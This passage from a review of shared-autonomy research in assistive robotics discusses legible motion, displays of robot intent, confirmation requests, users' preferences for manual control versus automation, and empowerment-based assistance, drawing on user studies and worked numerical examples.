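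Dragan and colleagues score a whole path by averaging the probability of the true goal over the movement, giving earlier moments more weight. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for the three rows, the straight path scores 0.57 and the bent one 0.70. A planner can start from the straight path and repeatedly shift it in whatever direction raises the score, which produces the exaggerated swing without anyone programming it in.

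How much exaggeration helps depends on the layout. In the earlier example, where the cups were 56 centimetres apart, a straight path would already give cup A a probability of 0.99 by the halfway point. If three cups stand in a row and the robot is reaching for the middle one, exaggeration can't help, because a bend to either side would suggest one of the other cups.

### How people read exaggerated motion

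Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, recruited 432 people online to test these definitions. The participants watched slowed-down videos in which a simulated dot, the robot HERB or a person reached for one of two objects close together. Some imagined the path they expected, then rated how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. They scored 0 if they were wrong, and if they were right, they scored higher the earlier they answered.

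The legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, compared with about 2.5 for random guessing. The difference was significant, but the choice of path accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores. The direct path matched people's expectations better for the dot and the person, but not for HERB. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, they got five different answers. One person thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. A planner designed on the assumption that everyone expects the shortest path will be wrong about how some people expect a robot arm to move.

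Exaggerating a path makes its goal clearer only up to a point. In a second experiment, with 297 responses, the dot followed one of seven paths, from direct to extremely bent. Legibility increased up to a moderate bend and then stopped improving. Dragan and Srinivasa then showed 90 people only the first half of a path. Those who saw the moderate bend identified the goal more confidently than those who saw the direct path or the most extreme bend. With the extreme bend, people were more likely to think the dot was going to neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa recommend limiting how far the path departs from the expected one.

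These people all watched the robot without steering it. In shared autonomy, the user sees the robot's action blended with their own command, and with an α of 0.25 only a quarter of the robot's sideways swing reaches the hand. A user who expects the direct route may also take the swing for a mistake and push against it. *Legible Shared Autonomy* proposes that the robot choose actions for how far they advance towards the inferred goal and how clearly they reveal it, so that users can adjust their steering.

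Legible motion conflicts with hedging. When the robot is unsure which cup the person wants, hedging means moving straight ahead, which leaves the hand 15.8 centimetres from each cup at the halfway point. The bent path leaves it 22.7 centimetres from cup B. Legible motion therefore makes a wrong guess easier to notice, but the hand has farther to travel to correct it. It is safest when the robot is already fairly sure of the goal.

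### Displaying the goal and the path

A display can show the robot's intention without changing its route. *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (Brooks and Szafir, 2020) tested such displays with 27 people who used a game controller to make a robot arm pick up four objects from a table. All wore an augmented-reality headset, which adds computer images to the wearer's view of the room. One group saw nothing about the assistant's intention. Another saw a sphere around the goal the assistant had inferred, and a third saw both the sphere and images of the robot's hand at the main points along its planned path.

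Each person worked first without assistance, then with α at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.99 in random order. The headset indicated which object to pick up next. Brooks and Szafir measured willingness to hand over control as the share of each successful movement in which the person gave no input.

| Measure | No display | Goal | Goal and path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the movement without user input | 32.7% | 38.8% | 58.2% |
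| Predictability rating (1 to 5) | 2.22 | 2.26 | 3.15 |
| Usability score (0 to 100) | 63.1 | 64.7 | 77.0 |

Displaying both goal and path significantly increased hands-off time and perceived predictability. The sphere alone had no significant effect on either. Neither usability scores nor the number of failed grasps differed significantly.

The sphere may have had a weak effect because users were mainly unsure about the path. Brooks and Szafir give the example of an arm that temporarily moves away from the right object because a joint has reached its limit. With a sphere around that object, the user can see that the assistant's guess is right, but needs the images of the path to see why the hand is moving away. However, people in the same group varied widely in how much they steered, and with only 27 people in three groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit of the sphere.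 It also had no group that saw the path without the sphere, so the path images may be enough by themselves.

The increase in hands-off time is good evidence that people were more willing to let the robot act, but it doesn't show that they worked faster. Under blending, the robot's hand moves at only α times the speed the robot commands when the user gives no input. If α is 0.5 and the user otherwise steers at full speed in the same direction as the robot, letting go for 58% of the time instead of 33% would lower the average speed from 0.84 to 0.71 of full speed. Brooks and Szafir counted commands rather than measuring time. People gave 88.8 commands per grasp without assistance and 43.6 with α at 0.99, a reduction that came from the assistance, not the display.

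Letting go is also desirable only when the robot has inferred the right goal. A good display leads people to yield to correct guesses and resist wrong ones, but an average over all grasps can't show whether a display does this or makes people yield to every guess. Brooks and Szafir did not report how often the robot inferred the wrong goal or how people reacted when it did.

### What a display costs

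Users have to look at a display and understand it, often while steering. *Head-Mounted Augmented Reality for Explainable Robotic Wheelchair Assistance* (Zolotas, Elsdon and Demiris, 2018) found that this can be a burden. The wheelchair followed the driver's joystick rather than inferring a destination, but when it predicted a collision, it chose a safer command close to the driver's. Drivers could be confused when the wheelchair didn't go where they steered.

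Sixteen able-bodied people drove a wheelchair four times along a route with a narrow passage, a doorway and obstacles. Half of the headset displays showed what the wheelchair was about to do: a grey path on the floor showed where the current command would lead, and green circles marked obstacles likely to make the wheelchair intervene. A pair of arrows showed the driver's command alongside the corrected one, and a floating screen showed the view behind the wheelchair. A control group wore the same headset with no displays.

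The control group was faster in all four rounds, including the last, when Zolotas and colleagues had switched the displays off for everyone. This is therefore weak evidence that the displays slowed people down. The groups may have differed in skill from the start, or the displays may have slowed learning.

Head direction was a more informative measure of attention. People in the control group faced the area where the green circles would have appeared for a median of 77.6% of the time. People with the displays faced that area for only 32.6% of the time and faced the arrows and the rear view for 48.4%. The displays thus drew their heads away from where drivers naturally looked. The headset's field of view was also only about 30 degrees wide and 17.5 degrees high, and some people said they rarely noticed the images on the floor.

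Many participants also misunderstood the arrows and wondered whether to steer to match the red one, which showed the wheelchair's corrected command, or just take note of it. Participants rated the arrows 3.1 out of 5 on average, and the path and the circles 2.4 each. The rear view was the most popular, at 4.1, and people who had it turned their heads less when reversing. But it showed them their surroundings rather than the wheelchair's intentions, so its popularity is weak evidence about the value of displaying intent.

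### Whether a display corrects wrong guesses

A display doesn't change the evidence the robot already has, so it can improve the robot's guess only by letting the user see the mistake and steer differently. The clearest benefit should therefore be faster correction. *Towards explainable shared control using augmented reality* (Zolotas and Demiris, 2020) reports that people using a later wheelchair system, which included a headset with eye tracking, recovered faster from adverse events that arose when their expectations and the wheelchair's behaviour didn't match. Faster recovery is useful even if such events remain just as common.

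The two-cup example shows how much time a display might save. If the robot moves straight towards cup A at 10 centimetres per second, its hand takes about 2.3 seconds to cover three quarters of the distance, and even then the observer's probability for cup A is only 0.69. A sphere around cup A would reveal the robot's guess immediately. A user who wanted cup B could then push away before the hand had gone far, and that push would also give the robot clearer evidence.

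How well this works depends on what the display shows. Brooks and Szafir's sphere appears as soon as one goal has a probability above 0.5. With two cups, it would appear after the slightest push in either direction and look the same at 0.51 as at 0.99. It would also misrepresent the robot's intent when the robot is hedging, because the robot may be moving forward to help with both cups.

If the user wants a spoon that isn't on the robot's list, a sphere around cup A will alert them to the mistake, but pushing towards the spoon won't correct it. The user can take over sooner, but the robot still can't help with the spoon.

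*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) describes a design that could separate these effects. Participants steer a robot by joystick without assistance, with assistance alone, or with the same assistance plus one of four kinds of feedback, which is either sparse or detailed and either visual or spoken. The first hypothesis is that feedback brings the robot's inferred goal closer to the user's true one. Others concern the number of corrections, understanding of the robot's goals, and trust. Testing the accuracy of the inferred goal separately from the number of corrections matters because fewer corrections could mean either that the robot makes fewer mistakes or that users have stopped challenging them. However, participants know which version they are testing, so their trust ratings may partly reflect what they expect feedback to do.

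Displays can change how people perceive a system even when the robot's movement stays the same. *AssistDLO* (2026) compares ways of helping people handle flexible objects such as ropes by remote control. Users rated a method that only added visual information as interfering significantly less than direct teleoperation, though neither alters the robot's movement. Interference ratings therefore can't be used to measure how much the robot interfered. Experts preferred the visual aid to the methods that intervened physically, whose actions they found harder to anticipate.

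### Asking for confirmation

A display leaves the user to notice a wrong guess, while a request for confirmation stops the robot from acting until the user has answered. Whether this saves time depends on how often the robot is wrong. In the earlier illustration, a right takeover saved about 9 seconds compared with timid help, a wrong one lost about 48, and a robot that was wrong in 10% of cases saved about 3 seconds on average. If each confirmation takes 2 seconds and the user always answers correctly, wrong takeovers no longer occur and the average saving is

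0.9 × 9 − 2 = 6.1 seconds

Confirmation takes more time than it saves when the robot is wrong in less than about 4% of cases. For a hot drink or a knife, it may still be worthwhile at a much lower error rate, because lost time is not the main concern.

If the robot often guesses wrong, its requests for confirmation become a nuisance, as Fu and colleagues' participants found with CASPER. In CASPER's own user study, Liu and colleagues measured lower workload and higher satisfaction with CASPER than with direct teleoperation or the two older prediction methods. But CASPER also guessed better than those methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of confirmation.

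A refusal gives the robot new evidence, but the value of that evidence depends on which goals the robot considers. If it considers only cups A and B, "no" to cup A identifies cup B. With ten equally likely goals, a refusal raises the probability of each remaining goal only from 0.10 to 0.11. If the person wants the spoon, a robot that considers only the two cups will wrongly conclude that they want cup B after a "no" to cup A.

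## Preferring manual control to faster help

Even when an assistant has the right goal and the user knows it, its help may be unwanted because the user would rather steer. On easy tasks where the robot's prediction was right, some of Dragan and Srinivasa's participants preferred the timid assistant because they felt more in control, although they took slightly longer with it.

People also turn down help for other reasons. Someone who has seen the robot fail may avoid it out of distrust, but would accept its help if they could be sure it was right. Someone new to the robot may find it strange at first and change their mind with practice. A real preference for control should persist even when the robot is always right and the person knows it well. Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment can't establish whether it does, because each participant also saw the robot head for the wrong object and used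 the assistants for only a few minutes.

### Three weeks with a robot arm

Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, in *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (2010), gave people much more practice. Ten people with spinal cord injuries in the neck used a robot arm for one to two hours a week over three weeks. They were 41 years old on average and had lived with their injuries for an average of nearly 17 years. They fetched six everyday objects from two shelves, one at countertop height and one near the floor.

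The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two groups. In the manual group, participants controlled every movement and rotation of the gripper. In the automatic group, they clicked on an object in a camera image, and the robot reached for and grasped it. Clicking identified the object they wanted, so the robot did not have to infer their goal.

After the third week, participants filled in a questionnaire about the effect of the device on their lives, with scores from −3 to 3.

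| Average score | Automatic group | Manual group |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 1.97 | 2.18 |
| Adaptability | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Self-esteem | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| Overall | 2.00 | 2.19 |

Both groups were very positive about the robot. The manual group's overall score was only 0.19 points higher on a six-point range, and Kim and colleagues did not report a significance test for this difference or the group sizes. In the automatic group, a correlation of −0.90 was significant and one of −0.70 was not, which suggests that the group had five to eight members. If each group had five, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±0.8 points, four times the difference itself. The manual group also scored lower on self-esteem, which is the opposite of what one might expect if doing the work themselves had made people prouder.

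The study also provides little evidence that people turned down *faster* help. In the 2010 paper, Kim and colleagues describe the automatic group as quicker. But *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) reports that both groups took about the same time by the end of the study. The manual group had learned to finish tasks faster and with fewer commands. Automatic control still required significantly less effort, and the later paper concludes only that satisfaction did not rise to match.

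Nobody in the study used both modes, so the results can show how satisfied people were with the mode they had, but not which one they would choose. Most participants could not pick up any of the six objects without help. Someone in the manual group might therefore have given the arm a high score because it let them pick things up at all, but switched to automatic control if they had been able to try it.

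Later papers have sometimes overstated the result. Dragan and Srinivasa summarise it as showing that users preferred a manual mode. Goldau, Pascher and colleagues, in *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, write that satisfaction was significantly higher in the manual group. The exit interviews are better evidence of a preference for control. Participants thought they could benefit from the robot's autonomy, but those who had used manual control said they were satisfied with being in charge.

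Kim and colleagues also found that people in the automatic group who needed more clicks were less satisfied (a correlation of −0.90). In the manual group, the correlation was −0.30 and not significant. They conclude that people tolerate their own poor performance better than a robot's. This is plausible, since people can understand their own mistakes more easily and can learn from them. But with about five people per group, one or two unhappy participants could produce a correlation as strong as −0.90.

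### How control feels when the robot is right

Sense of agency is the experience of causing and controlling what happens. The comparator model, a prominent theory, holds that people compare an action's expected result with its actual result, and that a noticeable mismatch weakens this experience. Researchers can measure sense of agency directly, by asking people whether they felt in control, or indirectly, by having them estimate the delay between their action and its effect. People tend to underestimate this delay when they caused the effect themselves.

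Collier and colleagues had 24 participants use a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a small can of tomato paste. The robot knew where the can was and always steered straight towards it, so it couldn't infer the wrong goal. The joystick alone set the speed, so at an α of 1 a person could start, stop or slow the arm but could not change its direction.

Each participant did five pairs of grasps without knowing the level of help, α. In the second grasp of each pair, α was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. In the first, α differed from that value by 0 to 0.4. Participants said which grasp involved more help, or that the two were equal. Most answered correctly when the levels differed by 0.2 or more, but at a difference of 0.1 most thought they were the same.

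Participants also rated the second grasp on four statements, such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." Their sense of agency fell on all four as α rose. Ratings at 0.5 differed significantly from those at every other level, but ratings at 0 and 0.25 did not differ significantly from each other, nor did those at 0.75 and 1. With only 24 ratings per level, a small drop between 0 and 0.25 could have gone undetected. Still, an assistant that keeps α at 0.1, as Fu and colleagues' does, probably reduces the user's sense of agency only slightly.

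The comparator model may explain why this happens even when the robot is right. Suppose a person steers straight ahead while the robot steers 40 degrees to the left at the same speed. The hand's direction then differs from the person's command by about 10 degrees at an α of 0.25, 20 degrees at 0.5, and about 30 degrees at 0.75. If both steered in the same direction, the hand would follow the person's command exactly at any α. Collier and colleagues' disagreement angle measures this mismatch.

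Better goal inference could not have prevented the loss in users' sense of agency, because the robot knew the goal in every trial. The loss might have been smaller if the robot had taken a path closer to the one the user would have chosen. Collier and colleagues cite experiments outside robotics in which automation increased people's sense of agency, so the loss is not inevitable.

The study also found that a stronger sense of agency correlated with longer paths (0.52 across 120 trials). Collier and colleagues interpret this as a possible trade-off between agency and performance. However, raising α weakened the sense of agency and also shortened the path by design, because it moved the arm closer to a straight line. The correlation therefore does not show that people who feel more in control take longer paths at a given level of help. In some trials with high α, the path was close to the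 shortest possible and the person's average agency rating was still above neutral.

A low rating for control is not necessarily a complaint. At an α of 1, someone who says they weren't controlling the arm's movement is largely correct, and they may have been happy to let the robot do it. To find out whether people mind losing control, researchers need to let them choose whether to give it up.

### What people choose when they can set the help

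In the second part of their study, Collier and colleagues gave participants a dial for α. Participants picked up a tall, thin bottle, which was fairly easy, and a golf ball on a tee, which required more precision. The researchers told them that speed didn't matter. After practising with the dial, each person completed eight recorded trials, for a total of 192.

In 53.6% of trials, the average α was at or near 0.5. This may not reflect a preference for equal control, because the dial started at 0.5 in every trial, and in 66.7% of trials participants did not change it while moving the arm. Some may have liked the starting level, and others may not have wanted to operate a dial and a joystick at once. Collier and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. Starting half the participants at 0.2 and the other half at 0.8 would help distinguish the two, because people who prefer 0.5 would move the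 dial there from either side.

When participants chose an extreme level of help, it was usually the high one. The average α was around 1 in 20.3% of trials and 0 in 4.7% (roughly 39 trials against 9). The same people had reported a weaker sense of agency at high α, so many were apparently willing to give up some of it. Most participants were under 31, and the researchers recruited them through a university, so their choices may differ from those of people who depend on a robot arm.

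Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, let people adjust both when the robot started helping and how much it helped. Their 17 participants, four of whom had spinal cord injuries, used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of two objects. The robot inferred which object they wanted, and its share of control, α, rose with its confidence. Three settings controlled this relationship: the confidence at which help began, the confidence at which it stopped increasing, and the highest α allowed.

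Participants first tried direct teleoperation and three fixed levels of assistance. They then said "more", "less", "little more" or "little less", and an operator changed the settings until they were satisfied, which took about ten minutes on average. Each participant did this for two tasks, positioning the hand to grasp an object and reaching into a bowl with a spoon, for a total of 34 rounds of adjustment.

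In 7 of the 34 rounds, participants were slower with their chosen level of assistance than with the maximum by at least one standard error. In 14 rounds, they switched control modes more often than with the maximum. Gopinath and colleagues conclude that people don't always try to minimise time or effort. That may well be right, but these counts are weak evidence for it because they are based on averages of only three trials per level. Even if the two levels were equally fast, chance would make the chosen one look that much slower in roughly five to nine of the 34 rounds. In 20 rounds, participants switched modes no more often with their chosen level than with the maximum.

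The changes between the two tasks are more informative. Participants began the second round of adjustment at the level they had chosen in the first. The 13 people without injuries then reduced the assistance significantly, although their performance got worse. The four people with injuries increased it significantly, became faster and switched modes less often. The reduction by people without injuries is the study's clearest sign that some people gave up performance for control, but they may not have noticed that they had slowed down. Distrust could also have contributed, because the robot had to infer the goal and participants rated its accuracy at 5.1 out of 7 on average.

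At a trade fair, 24 wheelchair users, almost all with limited arm and hand function, tried a robot arm that suggested useful directions of movement and let them decide whether to move along them. Goldau and colleagues then asked them how much automation they would like on a scale from 0 to 10. The most common answer was 5, and nobody chose the highest levels. Participants agreed that some automation would be helpful or even essential, but they wanted help controlling the robot rather than a robot that worked by itself.

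These answers come from people who would use such a robot, but during the study they tried only a system somewhere between full automation and conventional manual control. The middle of a scale is also an easy choice for someone without a strong opinion, as is the starting position of Collier and colleagues' dial.

### When people hand over control

Some experiments have found that people prefer faster help to manual control. In *Assisted Teleoperation Strategies for Aggressively Controlling a Robot Arm with 2D Input*, You and Hauser (2011) divided 22 novices into five groups, each using a mouse and a different control method to move a simulated robot arm through a cluttered space. Two methods gave direct control of the arm, and three helped it avoid obstacles. Participants with obstacle avoidance felt noticeably less in control. But one of the three obstacle-avoidance methods, which planned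 the arm's motion in real time, was twice as fast as any other method and received high ratings for safety, cooperation and overall satisfaction.

People can therefore feel less in control and still be satisfied with the help. With four or five people per group, the ratings are no more precise than Kim and colleagues', and again nobody compared the methods directly. But the gain in speed was much larger, and in a crowded simulation people may particularly value a robot that avoids collisions for them.

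People may also be glad to give up decisions about who does what. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) studied this in a laboratory version of a factory in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*. A participant, a robot and a human assistant fetched kits of parts and built a Lego model. Either the participant assigned all the tasks, the participant chose only their own and the robot assigned the rest, or the robot assigned everything.

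In an experiment by Gombolay and colleagues, participants preferred to let the robot assign all the tasks (p < 0.001), although the researchers had expected them to prefer sharing the assignments with it. When participants had more authority over the assignments, the team worked less smoothly and participants were less keen to work with the robot again.

This is good evidence that people don't always want more control, but weak evidence about steering. Assigning tasks under time constraints is difficult, and the robot did it better than participants did. Participants still fetched and assembled parts by hand, so they gave up the planning but kept control of their movements. When they assigned the work themselves, they tended to take on more than their share if their teammate was a robot.

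For people who cannot feed themselves, control can mean not depending on a caregiver. *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) tested a feeding robot with ten people with mobility impairments. In the least autonomous version, the participant chose the angle at which the fork picked up a piece of fruit, the angle at which it brought the fruit to their mouth, and when it did so. In each of three other versions, the robot made one of these decisions. The researchers also introduced some errors on purpose, and the robot recovered from them by itself.

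The study found no significant preference between the versions of the robot. Participants thought the least autonomous version required more effort than the fully autonomous robot they had used in an earlier part of the study, but would still have used it every day. Eight more people with mobility impairments watched videos of the robot feeding an actor, and their ratings showed no significant differences either. A moderate preference could easily have gone undetected in samples this small, so the results don't show that people were indifferent.

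Even in the least autonomous version, the robot carried out every movement, so the study shows how people felt about making a few decisions during a meal rather than steering the arm themselves. One participant, who had used a robot arm without any autonomy, said that picking up a single piece of fruit and bringing it to his mouth that way would take about 45 minutes, compared with an average of 1.5 minutes per trial in the study.

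One man who was paralysed from the neck down told the researchers, "Every little thing that I can do on my own is very important". Yet he wanted to give the robot a single command and let it decide everything except its speed. He disliked having to approve each step. For him, eating on his own meant eating without another person's help, and a more autonomous robot made that easier.

*Preserving Sense of Agency* supports this distinction. Participants rated four levels of robot autonomy for household tasks. Their sense of agency depended partly on whether the robot acted autonomously and partly on whether a third party had programmed or operated it. It stayed high when they had programmed the robot themselves, even though the robot acted on its own. But in risky situations, such as preparing a snack for a child with allergies, they preferred robots that gave them control significantly more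 strongly. Users who can decide in advance how a robot behaves may therefore not need to steer it, unless a mistake could be serious.

### Why preferences differ

Dragan and Srinivasa argue that task difficulty explains why You and Hauser's participants liked strong assistance and Kim and colleagues' participants did not. They judge difficulty by how much time the help saves. Both studies fit this explanation, since You and Hauser's motion planner halved the completion time, while Kim and colleagues' automatic control was no faster than manual control by the third week. Dragan and Srinivasa's own experiment is better evidence because it compared the same eight people across tasks. They all favoured aggressive help on hard tasks when the prediction was right, but disagreed about it on easy ones.

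But comparing the two earlier studies doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty. One used a simulation and the other a real arm, their participants had different physical abilities, and one lasted much longer. The two shelves in Kim and colleagues' study could have allowed a cleaner test. The manual group took significantly longer to fetch objects from the lower shelf than from the upper one, while the automatic group did not. But participants rated their satisfaction only once, so we don't know whether the manual group would have welcomed help with the lower shelf and refused it for the upper one.

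Disability probably matters partly because it makes the same movement harder. This would explain why Gopinath and colleagues' injured participants asked for more assistance in the second round while the others asked for less. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, the six people with greater mobility limitations also gave significantly higher ratings on the questions about control and effort than the four with milder ones. But they rated the robot as more useful in general, so their answers may reflect how much they needed a feeding robot at all.

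Disabled people don't necessarily want as much automation as possible. Automatic control did not clearly increase satisfaction among Kim and colleagues' ten participants, all of whom had spinal cord injuries. None of Goldau and colleagues' wheelchair users asked for the highest levels of automation. Collier and colleagues warn against applying their results to disabled people, who may experience agency differently from the study's participants.

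Practice can shift preferences towards either manual control or assistance. As people get better at steering, they have less to gain from help, and they may enjoy using a skill they have worked for. With practice, Kim and colleagues' manual group caught up with the automatic group. But people also get used to an assistant, as some of Javdani and colleagues' participants did with the hedging robot. An experiment in which people practise only with or only without assistance will tend to favour the condition they practised.

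The length of a study also affects how much effort matters to participants. Steering an arm for an hour in a laboratory can be an interesting challenge, but doing it at every meal for years may be exhausting, and the daily users in Herlant and colleagues' study often gave up on eating this way. Even Kim and colleagues' participants had only three to six hours with their robot. Someone who liked being in charge then might still want automatic control after a tiring day and manual control the next morning. To observe this, researchers would have to give people both modes at home for months and record when they used each one.

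## Help with tasks and choices people wanted to keep

People who are happy to let a robot control its own movements may still want to do the task or make the choice themselves, so they may not want help even when it leads to the right outcome. For example, a host who enjoys setting the table for guests may not care whether they move the robot arm with a joystick or a single command, but would mind coming back to find the table already set.

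Overriding a person's choice of outcome is a different failure from taking over a task they wanted to do themselves. In the feeding experiment by Javdani and colleagues, one participant complained that the fully autonomous robot ignored the marshmallow they wanted. An accurate guess or a button for each bite would have prevented this. Another participant said that full autonomy made them feel inadequate. A more accurate guess would not have solved that problem, and a robot that quickly brought exactly the right bite might have made it worse.

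Two remarks from 22 participants can't show how common either complaint is. All the participants could feed themselves, so people who depend on a caregiver may see such help differently.

### What people keep for themselves at meals

For *Design Principles for Robot-Assisted Feeding in Social Contexts* (2023), Nanavati, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues interviewed ten people who rely on caregivers to eat. None of them used a feeding robot, so the researchers showed them short videos of one at a family meal, a date and a brunch with friends. One participant looked forward to eating at their own pace and having control over what they ate. A man with quadriplegia who worked on the study as a researcher had let only his mother feed him for a long time. He said that if a robot did it, "it would be me feeding me".

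Another participant wanted her robot to feed her friends because she would feed them by hand if she had no disability. If the robot did this on its own initiative, her friends would get the same food, but it would no longer be a gesture from her.

People don't value every choice, however. One woman said that telling her caregiver how much food to take, and how to give it to her, would take up the whole conversation. A robot that asked for instructions at every bite could cause the same problem.

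These comments come from people imagining a robot, so they don't measure how people behave with one. Most participants also came through the contacts of the man with quadriplegia, who led the interviews and co-authored the study.

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, describes a robot that the same research group later built for use outside the laboratory. Six people with motor impairments used it to eat a meal in a cafeteria, office or conference room. One person also used it at home for five days and ate ten meals with it.

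Users point to a piece of food in a camera image, and the software offers three possible outlines of it. They pick one or point again, and the robot works out how to skewer the food. Users start the robot's actions through an app and can pause, go back or redirect it at any time, for example if they no longer want a bite by the time it reaches their mouth. They therefore keep the decisions about what to eat and when, while the robot handles the movement.

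Most users rated the robot above caregivers for independence and control. But this doesn't show how much they valued choosing each bite, because the study had no version in which the robot chose for them. The design also has practical benefits, since pointing helps the software handle unfamiliar food, and control over each stage lets users recover when the fork misses or a conversation interrupts them.

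### When the robot's guess changes the choice

A robot can also influence a choice without overruling the person, by moving early in a way that changes their decision. The outcome then matches the button the person pressed, so the robot's guess looks right. *Examining the Effects of Anticipatory Robot Assistance on Human Decision Making* (Newman, Biswas and colleagues, 2020) reports a test for this effect in 99 people who chose sweets from three bins and could keep what they chose.

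An eye tracker recorded where participants looked, and the robot used this to predict which bin they would choose, giving more weight to recent glances. In the main trial, before participants could press a button to choose, the robot arm moved towards the predicted favourite for one third of them and towards the bin they seemed to like least for another third. For the rest, it stayed still.

The researchers didn't ask participants beforehand which sweet they wanted, because the question might have changed their choice. They also used unfamiliar sweets and showed each person the early movement only once. These precautions make the choices more natural, but they leave no record of what anyone originally wanted. The prediction from eye movements is a poor substitute, because in an earlier trial without early movement it was right 44% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

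When the robot moved towards the predicted favourite bin, 14 of 33 people chose that bin. When the robot stayed still, 11 of 33 chose the predicted favourite. The difference was not significant. With groups this small, about 19 people would have had to choose the bin the robot moved towards for the difference to be significant. Moving towards the least-liked bin had no significant effect either.

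The evidence that the robot changed anyone's decision therefore comes from comments. One participant felt that the robot "wanted" them to take the middle bin, so they picked a different bin from the one they had originally wanted. Another saw the robot move to the sweet they wanted and briefly considered taking something else. A third said they would have chosen the robot's bin to save it work, but didn't like the wrapper. Some people may move towards the robot's choice and others away from it. These shifts would partly cancel out in the totals, so a small average difference doesn't rule out an influence on individuals.

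Newman and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which robots changed the intended course of 68% of 15 participants as they moved about a room. The effect weakened as people got used to the robots.

If such an influence is real, it makes a robot's accuracy hard to interpret. Suppose a robot guesses right for 44% of people, and one in ten of the rest goes along with its wrong guess. Its measured accuracy rises to about 50%, although its predictions are no better.

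*Visual Proactivity* (2026) treats this influence as potentially useful. In its handover example, a person is heading for one location, sees the robot moving towards another and goes there instead. This is good coordination if the person doesn't mind where the handover takes place. But if the robot influences their choice of food in the same way, they may give up something they wanted without either of them noticing.

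### Counting the value of doing it oneself

In a hypothetical example, a woman who uses a robot arm wants to pour tea for a guest. A full cup is worth 10 points to her. She succeeds 80% of the time by herself, and the robot succeeds 95% of the time. The effort of pouring subtracts 4 points, but doing it herself is worth 7. The robot could instead hold the cup steady while she pours, which would raise her chance of success to 95% and halve her effort.

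| Who pours | Outcome | Effort | Doing it herself | Total without the value of doing | Full total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She does, alone | 8 | −4 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| She does, while the robot steadies the cup | 9.5 | −2 | 7 | 7.5 | 14.5 |
| The robot | 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

An assistant scored only on outcome and effort would pour the tea, because that option has the highest total, 9.5. For the woman, it is the worst of the three options. Making the robot more reliable would not help, because she would still prefer to pour even if it never spilled. Its total would then rise to 10, which would give the assistant a stronger incentive to take over.

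The robot should still pour for her sometimes. When she is tired and doing it herself is worth only 1 point to her, the full total is 9.5 if the robot pours, 8.5 if it steadies the cup and 5 if she pours alone.

She steers the teapot towards the same cup whether she wants the robot's help that day or wants to reach the cup herself, so a robot that infers her goal perfectly may still fail to infer which she wants.

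### Helping without choosing a goal

Steadying the cup makes the task easier but leaves it to the person. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) make a similar distinction in *AvE*, using the example of a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person past the objects or move them so that the person can walk through.

They propose a robot that does the second kind of thing without inferring where the person wants to go. It tries to increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much their actions can affect what happens:

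empowerment = the highest possible mutual information between the person's actions and the state they lead to

Mutual information measures how much you learn about one thing by knowing another. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach.

In one example, a robot operates four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and D leads to the same place as C. With all the doors closed, the person can only stay where they are, so their empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Opening B and C gives them three places to be, which raises their empowerment to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Opening A or D as well adds nothing. A robot that tried to infer the goal might open only B when the person wanted to go through C.

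Du and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation where blocks trapped a person on a grid and a robot could move the blocks. The table shows the results for a person in the centre with a block on each side. The average number of steps excludes failed trials, which favours methods that often fail.

| Robot's method | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Inference from two goals, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
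| Inference from two goals, without the right one | 55% | 3.30 |
| Inference with every space as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increasing empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Goal inference was better when the list of possible goals was short and complete. Otherwise, the robot sometimes put a block on top of the person's goal. The simulated person then waited beside it, which gave the robot no further evidence, so neither made progress. Increasing the person's empowerment avoided this, but the person took a longer route.

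The evidence from real users comes from *Lunar Lander*, a computer game in which the player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Twenty people played it with two software copilots that could change their commands but could not see the landing site. Both copilots learned from rewards for landing there, and one also received a small bonus for empowerment.

Players landed successfully in 33% of games with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other copilot, a significant difference. They also found parts of the task significantly easier with the empowerment copilot. They rated their control over the lander higher with it, 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.6, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions.

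This is good evidence that the bonus produced a better copilot for this game. It is weaker evidence for assistance without goals, because both copilots learned from successful landings and the bonus was only a quick approximation of empowerment, based on how widely ten random continuations of the flight spread out. The study compared the copilots only with each other and didn't test whether players would have preferred to land without one.

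The approximation works less well in more complex settings. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, found that it did worse than random movement in versions of the grid with more blocks. They train an assistant to increase *effective* empowerment, which depends on what the person actually tends to do rather than everything they could do. The reward for each step is roughly

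log [P(later state | current state, person's action) ÷ P(later state | current state)]

Suppose the person has one button for cup A and another for cup B, and presses them equally often. If the robot brings the cup that matches the button, knowing which button the person pressed raises the probability of the right cup from 0.5 to 1, so the score is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the robot always brings cup A, the button makes no difference and the score is 0, even when the person wanted cup A.

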